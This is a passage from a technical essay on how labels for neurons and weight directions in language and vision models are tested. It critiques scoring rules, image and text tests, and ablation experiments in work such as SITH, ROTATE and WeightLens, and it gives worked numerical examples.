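In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of test for neurons in language models. A language model first explains a neuron from passages that activate it. Given only that explanation and a passage, a language model then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For example, if the actual activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 2, the correlation is 0.99. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so a high score means that the explanation predicts the pattern of activations, but not necessarily their strength.

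Jing Huang and colleagues re-examined these explanations later that year. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that mention a certain concept and on no others. Even the explanations with the best correlation scores had high error rates.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the choice of passages. Half of the passages in the simulation test were chosen because they strongly activated the neuron, and the other half were chosen at random. This mix makes it much easier for labels that are too broad to score well.

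### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Precision, recall and accuracy measure how well a label predicts which test images activate a neuron. Precision is the share of label-matching images that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating images that match the label. Accuracy is the share of all test images that either match the label and activate the neuron or do neither.

| Label | Matching images | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correlation |
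|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| dog | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99.5% | 0.71 |
| animal | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0.70 |

The label "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision, and "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall. Correlation drops to about 0.7 for both "dog" and "animal". Accuracy hardly drops, because the neuron is silent on 99% of the images, so even "submarine", which matches none of the images, would have an accuracy of 99%.

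Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring rules for such weaknesses. They started with neurons from vision and language models and a record of which inputs matched each neuron's concept. Then they either deleted half of the matches at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added random matches until there were twice as many, which made it too broad. A sound rule should give a lower score in both cases. A rule passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the test.

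Only five rules passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that both match the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these
- AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in a single number

Recall never dropped when the number of matches doubled. Most of the other failures came from rare concepts, for the same reason that accuracy fails in the pet example.

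Correlation passed only when the inputs were a representative sample. When half of them were chosen for high activation, the score dropped for only about 60% of neurons when the concept became too broad, because such a sample can miss the inputs that the broader concept wrongly includes. In the pet example, a sample of 25 activating images and 25 random ones has a 78% chance of including no non-pet animals, and "animal" then scores exactly as well as "pet".

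Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the rules on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the output layer of a classifier. They measured how well each rule separated correct labels from incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Ordinary correlation scored highest at 0.88, while correlation on the skewed sample scored 0.66 and recall scored 0.67.

### SITH's image test

Gentile and colleagues tested SITH's labels on the images in CC12M. For each singular vector, they ranked the images by the cosine similarity between the vector and the residual stream of the token that summarises the image, taken at the same layer as the head. They then gave a vision-language model the label and a collage of the top four images, and had it rate the match from 0 to 2. A rating of 2 requires only that two of the images show the same concept from the label, or that one shows it unmistakably and the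 others don't contradict it.

The ratings were high in all of the last four layers and highest in the last. Gentile and colleagues also rated labels that TextSpan chose from its own concept pool and from ConceptNet, and concluded that these labels were coarser and missed part of what the heads do. But TextSpan labels whole heads, so this comparison may mainly show that a label made for one vector fits that vector better than a label made for the whole head.

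The image test can catch mistranslated directions in earlier layers, which a reconstruction score can miss. If SITH labelled a direction for "round" as "red", the top images would show round things and the judge would see the mistake. So in earlier layers, good ratings are better evidence that the labels are right than good reconstruction scores are.

The test is easier to pass in the last layer. If an image's final stream vector resembles the singular vector, the image will be close in CLIP's shared space to the phrases SITH assigned to that singular vector. So if the label is close to the vector and CLIP works as intended, the top images for "red" will be red regardless of what the head does.

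What the head does is a separate matter, because an image can be similar to a singular vector without the head having written along it. For the summary token, the amount that a head writes along $v_i$ is

$$c_i = \sigma_i \sum_s A_s\,(x_s\cdot u_i)$$

where $x_s$ is the stream vector of patch $s$ as the head receives it and $A_s$ is the attention that the summary token pays to that patch. The image test doesn't compute this. It uses the whole stream, which also contains everything that earlier layers and other heads have written. Suppose the summary token's dot product with the "red" direction is 5 for a picture of a fire engine, none of it from this head, and 2 for a picture of a rose, all of it from this head. For streams of equal length, the test would rank the fire engine higher, although the head wrote "red" only for the rose.

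The mismatch is greater for reading directions. Gentile and colleagues also show top images for these, ranked by the summary token, but a head reads from whichever patches it attends to, before its layer has added anything. Ranking images by $c_i$ would test a singular pair more directly and would also show whether the head mostly adds or mostly subtracts the labelled direction.

Like recall, the test uses only inputs at the top of the scale, so it can't detect labels that are too broad. For example, "colourful things" would fit four red images about as well as "red". The test also lacks a control. In a collection of 12 million images, the top four images for almost any direction may have something in common, and a lenient judge may connect them to almost any label. Gentile and colleagues report no ratings for random directions or for labels swapped between vectors, either of which would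 show how much of the score comes from the labels.

### ROTATE's activating and neutral texts

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE by writing new inputs to fit each label. They took 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-2-2B, and used the channels of the gate vector $w_{gate}$, which largely controls whether the neuron fires. For each channel, the procedure was:

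1. Give the channel's description to a language model and ask for 40 texts that should activate the neuron and 40 unrelated, neutral ones.
2. Run all 80 texts through the model under study and record the neuron's highest activation on any token of each text.
3. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average is higher for the activating texts, with a significance level of 5%.

The test statistic divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

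$$t = \frac{\bar a_{act}-\bar a_{neu}}{\sqrt{s_{act}^2/40+s_{neu}^2/40}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation in each set and $s$ is the standard deviation. A channel passes if $t$ exceeds about 1.67. When both sets have the same spread, the averages need to differ by only 0.37 standard deviations. With that difference, if the activations follow a bell curve, an activating text would produce a higher activation than a neutral one in about 60% of random pairs. A pass therefore means that the label has some connection, possibly a weak one, to the neuron's activity.

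For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues also labelled each neuron with the 15 sparse-autoencoder features closest to its gate vector. They tried both the existing descriptions of these features on Neuronpedia, a public database, and new ones generated with ROTATE's own procedure. The new descriptions make the comparison fairer, because the two methods then differ only in their directions. They also did slightly better, so the table uses them.

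| Model and layer | ROTATE | Autoencoder features | Random | ROTATE, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The last column estimates the share of labels that are right, assuming that right labels always pass and wrong ones pass as often as random labels. ROTATE beats the autoencoder features in every layer, but in Gemma-2 perhaps only a third of its labels are right. The Neuronpedia descriptions scored between 0.33 and 0.45.

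The real share could be higher, because a correct label can fail the test. The test is one-sided and counts only texts that raise the neuron's activation, but some channels of a gate vector lower it. For example, one channel of a Gemma-2 neuron has "school" as its top token and dampens the neuron's response to texts about school.

In tests on a wider set of layers, the pass rate for Llama-3.1 was about 50% in layers 4 and 8, well below the 71% in layer 18. For Gemma-2, it stayed between 43% and 47% in all five layers tested, from layer 2 to layer 24. Avrahamy and colleagues describe the strongest gains as concentrated in the middle and late layers, but on this test that is true only of Llama-3.1.

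### Why random labels pass so often

A t-test at the 5% level should pass only 5% of labels that have nothing to do with the neuron, but random labels passed 17% to 25% of the time. The 5% figure holds only if the activating and neutral texts come from the same source, and here they never do. The activating texts all share one theme, while the neutral texts are about anything else, so most neurons will respond at least slightly differently to the two sets even when the label is wrong.

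Suppose a neuron responds to computer code but is wrongly labelled "car engines". If the neutral texts are about kittens and the weather, the neuron may respond slightly more to texts about engines because they are also technical, and the label passes. If the wrong label were "kittens" and some neutral texts were about software, the neuron would respond more to the neutral texts and the label would fail. If such accidental differences were always large and equally likely in either direction, half of all random labels would pass. The observed rates are what one would expect if the accidental differences were typically 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

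The rates are plausible, but interpreting them also depends on where the random labels came from. Avrahamy and colleagues describe the baseline for this test only as chance-level performance. For another test, they used channels of other neurons. If they did the same here, the baseline is good, because the wrong labels are written in the same style as the right ones. Labels for random vectors might be vaguer, which could make them pass more or less often.

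The way the test generates its texts also limits what a pass shows. The prompt specifies literal examples that contain words from the description. If a channel's top tokens are "until" and "Until" and its description mentions them, the activating texts will probably contain "until". A neuron that responds only to this word would pass under the label "expressions of time", even if it did not respond to "before" or "as soon as".

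Tests of this kind also can't detect labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in the scoring rule closest to ROTATE's, which compares average activation on matching and non-matching inputs. They argue that any test on inputs generated from a label has the same weakness, because it never includes the activating inputs that the label leaves out. This matters little for a single channel, which is supposed to cover only part of what its neuron does. But a separate test is needed to check whether the channels together cover the neuron.

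Two simpler ways of splitting a neuron's weights did much worse on Gemma-2. One lists the 50 tokens that the neuron promotes most, masks them and repeats. 10% of its labels passed, a lower rate than for random labels. The other is FastICA, a standard algorithm that, like ROTATE, searches for high kurtosis. 25% of its labels passed. This suggests that ROTATE's results don't come merely from looking for peaked directions or from having a language model write the descriptions. However, the samples were small, with 20 neurons for the token lists.

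### Matching texts to channels

To measure completeness, Avrahamy and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 1,000 inputs that most activated each neuron. For each input, they found the channel whose dot product with the stream vector was largest. They then gave a language model the text, with the most active token marked, and five descriptions, one of this channel and four of channels from other neurons. The model had to choose the description that best explained why the neuron had fired.

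For instance, if the marked word was "wasn't", the right answer might describe negative contractions, and the wrong answers might describe horse riding or software. The judge chose correctly in 49% to 60% of cases for ROTATE and 36% to 49% for autoencoder features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

From this, Avrahamy and colleagues infer that the channels cover most of a neuron's top activations. That seems to be an overestimate, because the judge got some answers right by chance. If the judge identifies the right description in a share $k$ of cases and otherwise picks at random from five, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/5$. An accuracy of 49% to 60% then gives a $k$ of 36% to 50%. The main results also come from the two layers in each model that did best on this test. In the other five layers they tried, accuracy was between 36% and 44%.

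A more basic problem is that the test uses whichever of a neuron's 50 channels is most similar to the current stream vector. If the text is about horses, that channel will probably have something to do with horses or animals, because it is the best match out of 50. The judge could then easily tell its description from four unrelated ones, even if the channel played no part in activating the neuron. A stricter control would take the best match among the 50 channels of some other neuron and see how often the judge picks that channel's description. If the judge picked it nearly as often, the test would be measuring how well vocabulary directions match texts in general.

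The 20% baseline, which assumes blind guessing, is also uncertain. The repeated token lists scored only 4%, perhaps because their descriptions were so vague that the judge preferred almost any alternative. If so, scores depend on how specific a description is as well as whether it is correct, and meaningless labels would not necessarily score 20%.

### Comparing whole descriptions

Readers usually want one description of a neuron rather than 50. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore merged each neuron's channel descriptions and compared the result with two alternatives, using 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1. MaxAct++ uses published descriptions based on highly activating text, selected by how well a simulator could predict the neuron's activations from them. MaxAct+VocabProj has a language model write a description from 20 highly activating texts and the tokens in the neuron's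 vocabulary projection. A judge saw an activating text with two competing descriptions and chose the one that explained it better. Each comparison ran twice with the order swapped, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times.

ROTATE won more often than it lost in nearly every setting. Its lead over MaxAct++ was largest on inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 inputs from the Pile, it was nearly tied with MaxAct+VocabProj. These results make sense if descriptions based on the most strongly activating inputs capture a neuron's behaviour at peak activation but miss what it does at moderate activation.

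The judge's instructions could also explain this result. Under them, the judge should prefer a description if at least one of its themes fits the text, and should not penalise themes that don't fit. This effectively measures recall, so descriptions with more themes have an advantage. If each theme independently had a 10% chance of fitting a random text, a description with two themes would fit 19% of texts and one with eight would fit 57%.

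Neuron 6946 in layer 22 shows how this can happen. ROTATE's description covers sleep, altered consciousness, restarting, function words, bursting, central locations, hanging and code for filtering arrays. The competing description mentions only sleep, pronouns and common function words. The judge preferred ROTATE's description on a piece of C++ code that returns a host name. Only that description mentions code, but this code doesn't filter an array. The comparison also doesn't show whether the neuron responds to bursting or hanging.

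ROTATE's advantage may still be real, since neurons often respond to several unrelated things and a description that lists only one is incomplete. But to know whether the extra themes are accurate, the judge would also need to see any texts that match the descriptions but don't activate the neuron.

### Testing tokens one at a time

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a labelling method that includes a test of behaviour. It labels the features of transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These directions come from the transcoder's weights rather than the original model's, but the approach would also apply to a model's own reading directions.

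WeightLens first projects a feature's reading vector onto the input embeddings and keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the rest, depending on the model. It also adds tokens from the labels of earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one. Then it runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens form the label. WeightLens can also add tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but it can't check them.

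At least one token was validated for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B, and the rest got no label. The unlabelled features may respond only to certain combinations of words, which a test on single tokens can't reveal. Labels based on activating text also tended to be poor for these features, so leaving them unlabelled seems better than attaching a list of tokens that only the weights support.

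Every surviving token has already passed one test, so a fair evaluation needs new inputs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore scored about 250 features per layer with a separate framework. The framework has a language model write texts to match each label, then compares the feature's response to those texts with its response to random text. WeightLens labels predicted what activates a feature as well as or better than labels based on activating text. The activation-based labels did better on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't match. A feature that responds to "bank" on its own may also respond to phrases that a list of tokens doesn't cover.

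### Predicting the output

All of these tests concern what activates a component, but many weight labels describe what it writes. The two can differ even within one component. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a Gemma-2 feature in layer 21 that activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect on the output is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label based on this feature's inputs would fail a test of its outputs, and vice versa.

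Researchers can check an output label on ordinary text without changing the model. A feature's direct contribution to a token's score is roughly the feature's activation multiplied by the token's entry in the vocabulary projection of the feature's writing vector, after a correction for the layers in between. If the label is right, the tokens it names should receive large contributions whenever the feature is active. Golimblevskaia and colleagues calculated such contributions over 15 generated tokens. Features in early layers rarely influenced the output directly. In deeper layers, most of the influence was on the next token, though some features affected longer phrases.

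In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and colleagues compared labels written from activating inputs with labels based on output tokens. The input-based labels often failed to describe a feature's effect on the output. The output-based labels described this effect better, and labels that drew on both sources did best on both input and output tests. ROTATE's channel descriptions also draw on both sources. For the writing vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues relied on ablation, which changes the weights instead of just observing the model.

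### How many inputs a test needs

Even with a good scoring rule, a score from a finite set of inputs is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far off it can be. They treat finding a concept that fits a given neuron as the reverse of training a network to fit a given concept. This lets them adapt standard results about how well a trained model will do on new data to labels.

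Suppose a method tries every concept in a pool $C$ on $n$ inputs and keeps the one that agrees best with the neuron. For accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every concept is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The chosen concept is then at most $2r$ worse than the best one in the pool. For precision, $n$ counts only the inputs that match the concept, and for recall, only those that activate the neuron.

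Testing a rare concept therefore requires many inputs. With the 1.35 million concepts in ConceptNet and 95% confidence, measuring precision to within 0.1 takes about 890 matching inputs. If the concept appears in one image out of 1,000, finding that many takes about 890,000 images. The size of the concept pool matters much less than the concept's rarity. TextSpan's pool is nearly 400 times smaller than ConceptNet's, but would still require about 590 matching inputs.

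Testing a label derived from weights takes fewer inputs. Much of the uncertainty comes from trying many concepts on the same data, since one of them may fit by luck. If a method has already chosen a label from the weights, researchers need to test only that concept, so $|C|$ is 1 and about 185 matching inputs are enough. This advantage shrinks if researchers test thousands of labels and report the best ones, or if the labels were partly written from the test data.

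In simulations, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy settled on its true value faster than the other four rules they tried, even for a concept that appeared once in 1,000 inputs. But accuracy is also one of the rules that fail to distinguish good labels from bad ones when a concept is rare, so a small error bar doesn't mean it is worth measuring.

They also study stability, or whether a different sample of inputs would lead to the same label. Their method repeats the labelling on many resampled versions of the dataset and returns a set of candidate concepts that includes the right one with a guaranteed probability. If "dog" won on 60 of 100 resampled datasets and "wolf" on most of the others, reporting only "dog" would leave out this uncertainty. A purely weight-based label doesn't vary with the sample, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true. SITH could return the same wrong phrase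 every time if the right one is missing from its pool.

### When the dataset creates the pattern

These guarantees assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs one cares about. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help if the source is too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes the resulting problem in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but the same neuron could appear to represent a different theme when the sentences came from another dataset. The effect also occurred for combinations of neurons, so it applies to directions in general.

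Suppose a component responds to the direction (0.7, 0.7), where the first axis stands for sport and the second for law. In a collection of sports reports, the texts differ mostly along the first axis, so the top examples will be those with the most sport. For the same reason, the top examples in a collection of court rulings will be those with the most law. Either collection would seem to confirm a label that names one topic, and more texts from the same collection would strengthen that impression. Only a mixed collection would show that the component responds to both topics.

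A related problem arises when two concepts always occur together. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is labelled as detecting cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to markings used by a particular hospital. If most of the X-rays with cloudy lungs in the test set came from that hospital, the label could score highly on precision, recall and correlation, and it would take X-rays from other hospitals to show that the label is wrong.

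Deriving a label from the weights keeps the dataset from suggesting it, but a wrong label can still pass because of the dataset used to test it. Gentile and colleagues tested SITH only on the image collection that supplied the average image vector for its labels. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neuron descriptions on both the Pile and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. ROTATE's lead over MaxAct+VocabProj was larger on FineWeb than on the most strongly activating texts from the Pile. This is some evidence that ROTATE's descriptions don't depend on the collection that supplied their example passages, although the judge's leniency towards long lists applied to both comparisons.

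## Testing labels by changing the weights

A component can respond to a concept without affecting the model's answers. Researchers have to change the weights to find out whether a labelled direction affects the answers, and whether it does so in the way its label implies. They have rebuilt directions from their labels, deleted single directions, and used labels to decide which directions to weaken or strengthen.

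### Replacing directions with copies built from labels

Gentile and colleagues tried the first approach on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. They replaced the heads' singular vectors with the versions that SITH rebuilds from its labels. If only the writing directions change, which the paper's focus on them suggests, each head's VO matrix goes from

$$\sum_i \sigma_i v_i u_i^T \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_i \sigma_i \hat v_i u_i^T$$

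where $\hat v_i$ is the rebuilt vector. The head still reads the same things with the same strengths, but it writes what its labels describe.

Gentile and colleagues then measured zero-shot accuracy, which is how often CLIP picks the right class by comparing an image with the name of each class. They used four datasets, including flowers, cars and pets. For comparison, they tested the intact model and a version with every head in the layer set to zero. They show the accuracies only in a plot, but describe the loss from replacement as negligible.

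This is surprising because the rebuilt vectors are poor copies of the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.7. The missing part may be mostly noise, as Gentile and colleagues suggest, or it may lie in the dimensions that the final projection discards, which should matter little this late in the network. In either case, the labels contain nearly everything the classifier needs.

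The alternative is that the test can't detect a bad label. The edited heads belong to one layer out of 24, and they add to a stream that the earlier layers have already filled. A better measure than the drop in accuracy is the share of the heads' contribution that survives:

$$\frac{A_{replaced}-A_{zeroed}}{A_{intact}-A_{zeroed}}$$

Suppose the intact model scores 75% and the model with replaced vectors scores 74.5%, a loss of half a point. How much of the heads' contribution the labels have preserved depends on the score with the heads zeroed. If that score is 65%, the labels have preserved 95% of the contribution. If it is 74.6%, the model does slightly worse with the replaced vectors than with the heads zeroed.

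Classification can also work despite large errors in the vectors. Suppose every rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the original and its error points in a random direction. The head's output then keeps 60% of its original strength and gains noise with 80% of the original length. But the noise is spread over 1,024 dimensions, so along any single direction, such as the one that separates roses from tulips, it is typically about 2.5% of the original length (0.8/√1,024). The signal is weaker but keeps its direction, so the ranking of the classes may not change.

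Shuffling the labels would help settle this. Each singular vector would get the reconstruction of another vector in the same layer, while the reading directions and singular values would stay the same. If the labels carry the information, accuracy should fall to the level measured with the heads zeroed, or lower, because a head that writes the wrong concept could do more harm than a zeroed one. If accuracy stays near that of the intact model, the original result is no evidence for the labels. Shuffling within each head would be a stricter test, since a head whose directions all represent colours would still write colours. Shuffled and correct reconstructions both contain the average image embedding, so any effect it has would appear in both.

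One could also test the claim about the missing part directly by having the heads write only what the labels leave out. If that part plays no role in classification, the model should do no better than it does with the heads zeroed.

The number of concepts in a label also affects how strong the evidence is, and Gentile and colleagues ran the replacement with labels of several lengths. As the chance calculation for fidelity suggested, 50 concepts from a pool the size of ConceptNet might copy even a random direction fairly well, so good accuracy with that many may show only that the copying worked. Good accuracy with five would be better evidence, especially if five shuffled concepts failed.

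### Deleting a singular term

To remove a singular pair from a matrix, one subtracts its term:

$$M' = M - \sigma_i v_i u_i^T$$

In the small matrix used earlier to introduce SVD, deleting the strongest term gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} - 10\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (3, 4), which used to produce (50, 0), now produces (0, 0). The input (4, −3) still produces (0, 25). Because the directions are perpendicular, deleting one doesn't change what the matrix does to the others. The deletion also removes both the positive and negative ends of the direction, so the arbitrary sign of a singular vector doesn't matter.

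For a language model, the direct effect on the output is easy to work out. If a head writes an amount $c_i$ along $v_i$, deleting the term lowers the score of token $t$ by

$$c_i\,(v_i\cdot U_t)$$

where $U_t$ is the token's column in the output embedding matrix. The second factor is the same number that put the token on the label's list in the first place. So if the head is writing along $v_i$, the deletion has to lower the tokens in the label more than others. The experiment can still reveal whether $c_i$ is large on the texts where the label would lead one to expect it, and whether later layers leave the effect alone.

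The 2022 study of GPT-2's singular vectors included an early experiment of this kind. The researchers deleted the "fire" direction from a late head of GPT-2 medium and gave the model a prompt for which "fire" was the obvious next word. This lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions from the same head did. Deleting a direction labelled "ice" raised the log-probability of "fire".

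Both results fit the labels, though they come from one head and one prompt. The researchers also found that deleting a direction from a single head or MLP was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour, because many layers seem to do similar work. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the score of "fire", for a total of 10, and the only other candidate has a score of 6. The model gives "fire" a probability of 98%. Deleting one component lowers the score to 9 and the probability to 95%, so the model still answers "fire" even though the component did what its label described.

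A small overall effect is therefore weak evidence against a label. A more useful test is whether the deletion affects the labelled concept more than other concepts. One reader of the study suggested finding all the writing directions that correspond to "fire", removing their direct effect on the output together, and checking whether the model fails on sentences where "fire" comes next. This would avoid much of the redundancy problem and show whether the labelling had identified most of the directions involved.

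### Removing a channel from what a neuron reads

ROTATE's channels are not singular vectors, but Avrahamy and colleagues remove them in a similar way. For a neuron's weight vector $w$ and a channel $v$ of length one, they subtract the part of $w$ that lies along $v$:

$$w_{ablated} = w - (w\cdot v)\,v$$

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on the gate vectors. As in their matching test, they assigned each of a neuron's most activating inputs to the channel with the largest dot product, then compared the neuron's activation before and after removing a channel. The activation fell to near zero on inputs assigned to the removed channel and stayed close to its original value on inputs assigned to other channels. They conclude that each channel controls a distinct part of the neuron's behaviour.

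Much of this pattern follows from how they assigned the inputs. After the ablation, the neuron's response to a stream vector $x$ is

$$w_{ablated}\cdot x = w\cdot x - (w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$$

Choosing inputs with a large $v\cdot x$ selects those whose response changes a lot when $v$ is removed from $w$. Take $w$ = (1, 0) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The ablated vector is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to $v$. For the input $v$ itself, the response falls from 0.6 to 0. For the input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $v$, the response stays at 0.8. The response to $v$ would fall to 0 in the same way for any $v$ that isn't perpendicular to $w$, whether or not $v$ corresponds to a concept.

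Selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose the 50 channels of a Gemma-2 neuron were meaningless, each having a cosine of 0.42 with the neuron (the figure used earlier for a single channel) but otherwise pointing in a random direction of the 2,304-dimensional stream. For an input with a cosine of 0.2 to the neuron, removing the best-matching channel would leave about 74% of the dot product, and removing one of the others would leave about 83%. The dot product can fall to near zero only if the inputs lie along the channels much more than they would by chance. The neuron's nonlinear function exaggerates the drop, but not enough to turn 74% into almost nothing. In Llama-3.1, for example, reducing the gate's dot product from 2 to 0.5 reduces its output to 18% of what it was, rather than 25%.

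So the channels seem to match directions that are common in the neuron's inputs, but those directions may be common in all text, since stream vectors are far from random. A fairer control would take the channels of a different neuron, tilt each one towards $w$ until its cosine with $w$ matched that of a real channel, and assign inputs to them by the same rule. If removing these also stopped the neuron from firing, the test would give no reason to prefer the real channels as an explanation of the neuron.

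Avrahamy and colleagues chose the inputs for this test by their dot products with $v$, so the test does not use the channel's description. A test of the label would use texts written to match the description and measure whether removing the channel reduces the neuron's response to them more than its response to other activating texts. This would need little extra work, because they had already generated such texts for their test of activation.

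### Removing a channel from what a neuron writes

A neuron adds its whole writing vector whenever it fires, so the vector doesn't select inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore used a technique called Patchscopes to get a description of the vector from the language model. They gave the model a prompt that contained a few examples of repeated words, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and ended with a placeholder. They then replaced the model's initial stream vector at the placeholder with the neuron's writing vector, to prompt the model to repeat whatever the vector expressed. They first multiplied the writing vector by 400, because writing vectors in Gemma-2 have lengths of only 0.5 to 2, while token embeddings have lengths of roughly 100 to 150.

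They sampled up to eight tokens at a time, 20 times for the original vector and 10 times for the ablated one. They measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50. Removing a channel reduced the share of its own tokens by 87% to 90% on average, depending on the model and layer. For the channel whose top tokens were "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't", the share fell from about 18% to about 2%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased the share by 14% to 24% on average.

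Avrahamy and colleagues attribute the increase to less competition from the removed channel, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. If one channel's tokens fall from 18% to 2% of the output, the combined share of all other tokens rises from 82% to 98%, a relative increase of 20%. But individual results had standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel often changed another's share considerably. Some of this spread may be sampling noise, since a channel whose tokens make up 2% of the output would be missing from about one in five samples of 80 tokens by chance. The average is close to what clean separation would produce, but the spread is too wide to show that any particular pair of channels is separate.

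The large drop in a channel's own tokens is also less telling than it looks, because those tokens come from $v$ itself. Subtracting the channel changes the neuron's vocabulary projection to

$$w_{ablated}U = wU - (w\cdot v)\,vU$$

and the 50 tokens are the ones with the highest scores in $vU$. When $w\cdot v$ is positive, the subtraction must lower their scores more than those of any other tokens. The experiment does add something, since the vector passes through the whole model before any words come out, and the change in projection could have got lost on the way.

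This test still differs from normal use, in which the neuron adds a small vector to a full stream in a middle layer. Here, an enlarged copy of that vector replaces the stream at the start of the network. A test closer to normal use would remove the channel from the neuron's weights, run the model on text that activates the neuron, and measure the next-token probabilities. To test the description as well as the token list, researchers could track words that fit the description but are not among the 50 tokens. If a channel's label is "waiting and delay", removing the channel should also make "postponed" less likely.

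### Finding the directions that a task needs

Researchers can also start from a task and look for the directions it depends on. For *Beyond Components*, the study mentioned earlier for its finding that few singular directions matter to any one task, they split the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and gave each direction an adjustable mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. The direction then processes

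$$m_k\,x + (1-m_k)\,x_{corrupt}$$

where $x$ comes from the original prompt and $x_{corrupt}$ from a similar prompt with a different answer. A masked direction therefore stays active but carries information from the wrong prompt. This avoids a problem with plain deletion, which can give later layers inputs unlike any they met in training. (The query-key matrices are an exception, and there the mask simply weakens the direction.)

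Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while masking as many directions as possible. The table gives results for three tasks. In the first, the model must supply the other name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved from the originals, and exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the same answer as the full one.

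| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the other name | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Continue with a larger number | 95% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |

The researchers describe the effect on the last two tasks as minimal. That is fair for the pronoun task, but on the number task, an exact match of 0.33 means that the masked model usually chose a different number. Many numbers are correct in that task, so the model may often have switched from one right answer to another, but exact match doesn't measure how often this happened.

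The trained masks selected directions that did much better than random ones and better than those with the largest singular values. This is good evidence that some singular directions matter more to a task than others, and that the size of the singular value alone doesn't identify them. In the pronoun task, changing how strongly the model wrote along certain directions also flipped its choice between "he" and "she" every time.

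The study's own labels for single directions have less support. In one head that matters for the names task, the researchers describe one direction as separating people from actions, because "Jerry" and "Mary" give it positive values while "went" and "gave" give it negative ones. Another direction responds to names in general, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. These descriptions are based on the directions' activity on example sentences. The masks show that the model uses a direction for the task, but many descriptions of what the direction does would fit that result. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown what causal role each direction plays.

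Masks like these could still be a good test of labels made from weights. Someone who had seen only the labels would predict which directions the training would keep for a given task. If labels about people and names picked out the directions needed for the names task better than shuffled labels or singular values alone did, they would be informative about what the model relies on.

### Deleting backgrounds in CLIP

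Gentile and colleagues put labels to practical use on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which many birds appear against the wrong background. A classifier that relies on the background will mistake a land bird against a water background for a water bird. The usual measure of this problem is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model classifies worst.

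For this edit, GPT-5-mini read SITH's labels and rated each writing direction's relation to backgrounds or locations from 1 to 5. Gentile and colleagues deleted every direction rated 3 or higher. They compared this edit with deleting the same number of random singular values, averaged over five runs, and with deleting whole heads chosen using TextSpan's labels.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
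|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads, from TextSpan's labels | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions, from SITH's labels | 82.7% | 70.6% |

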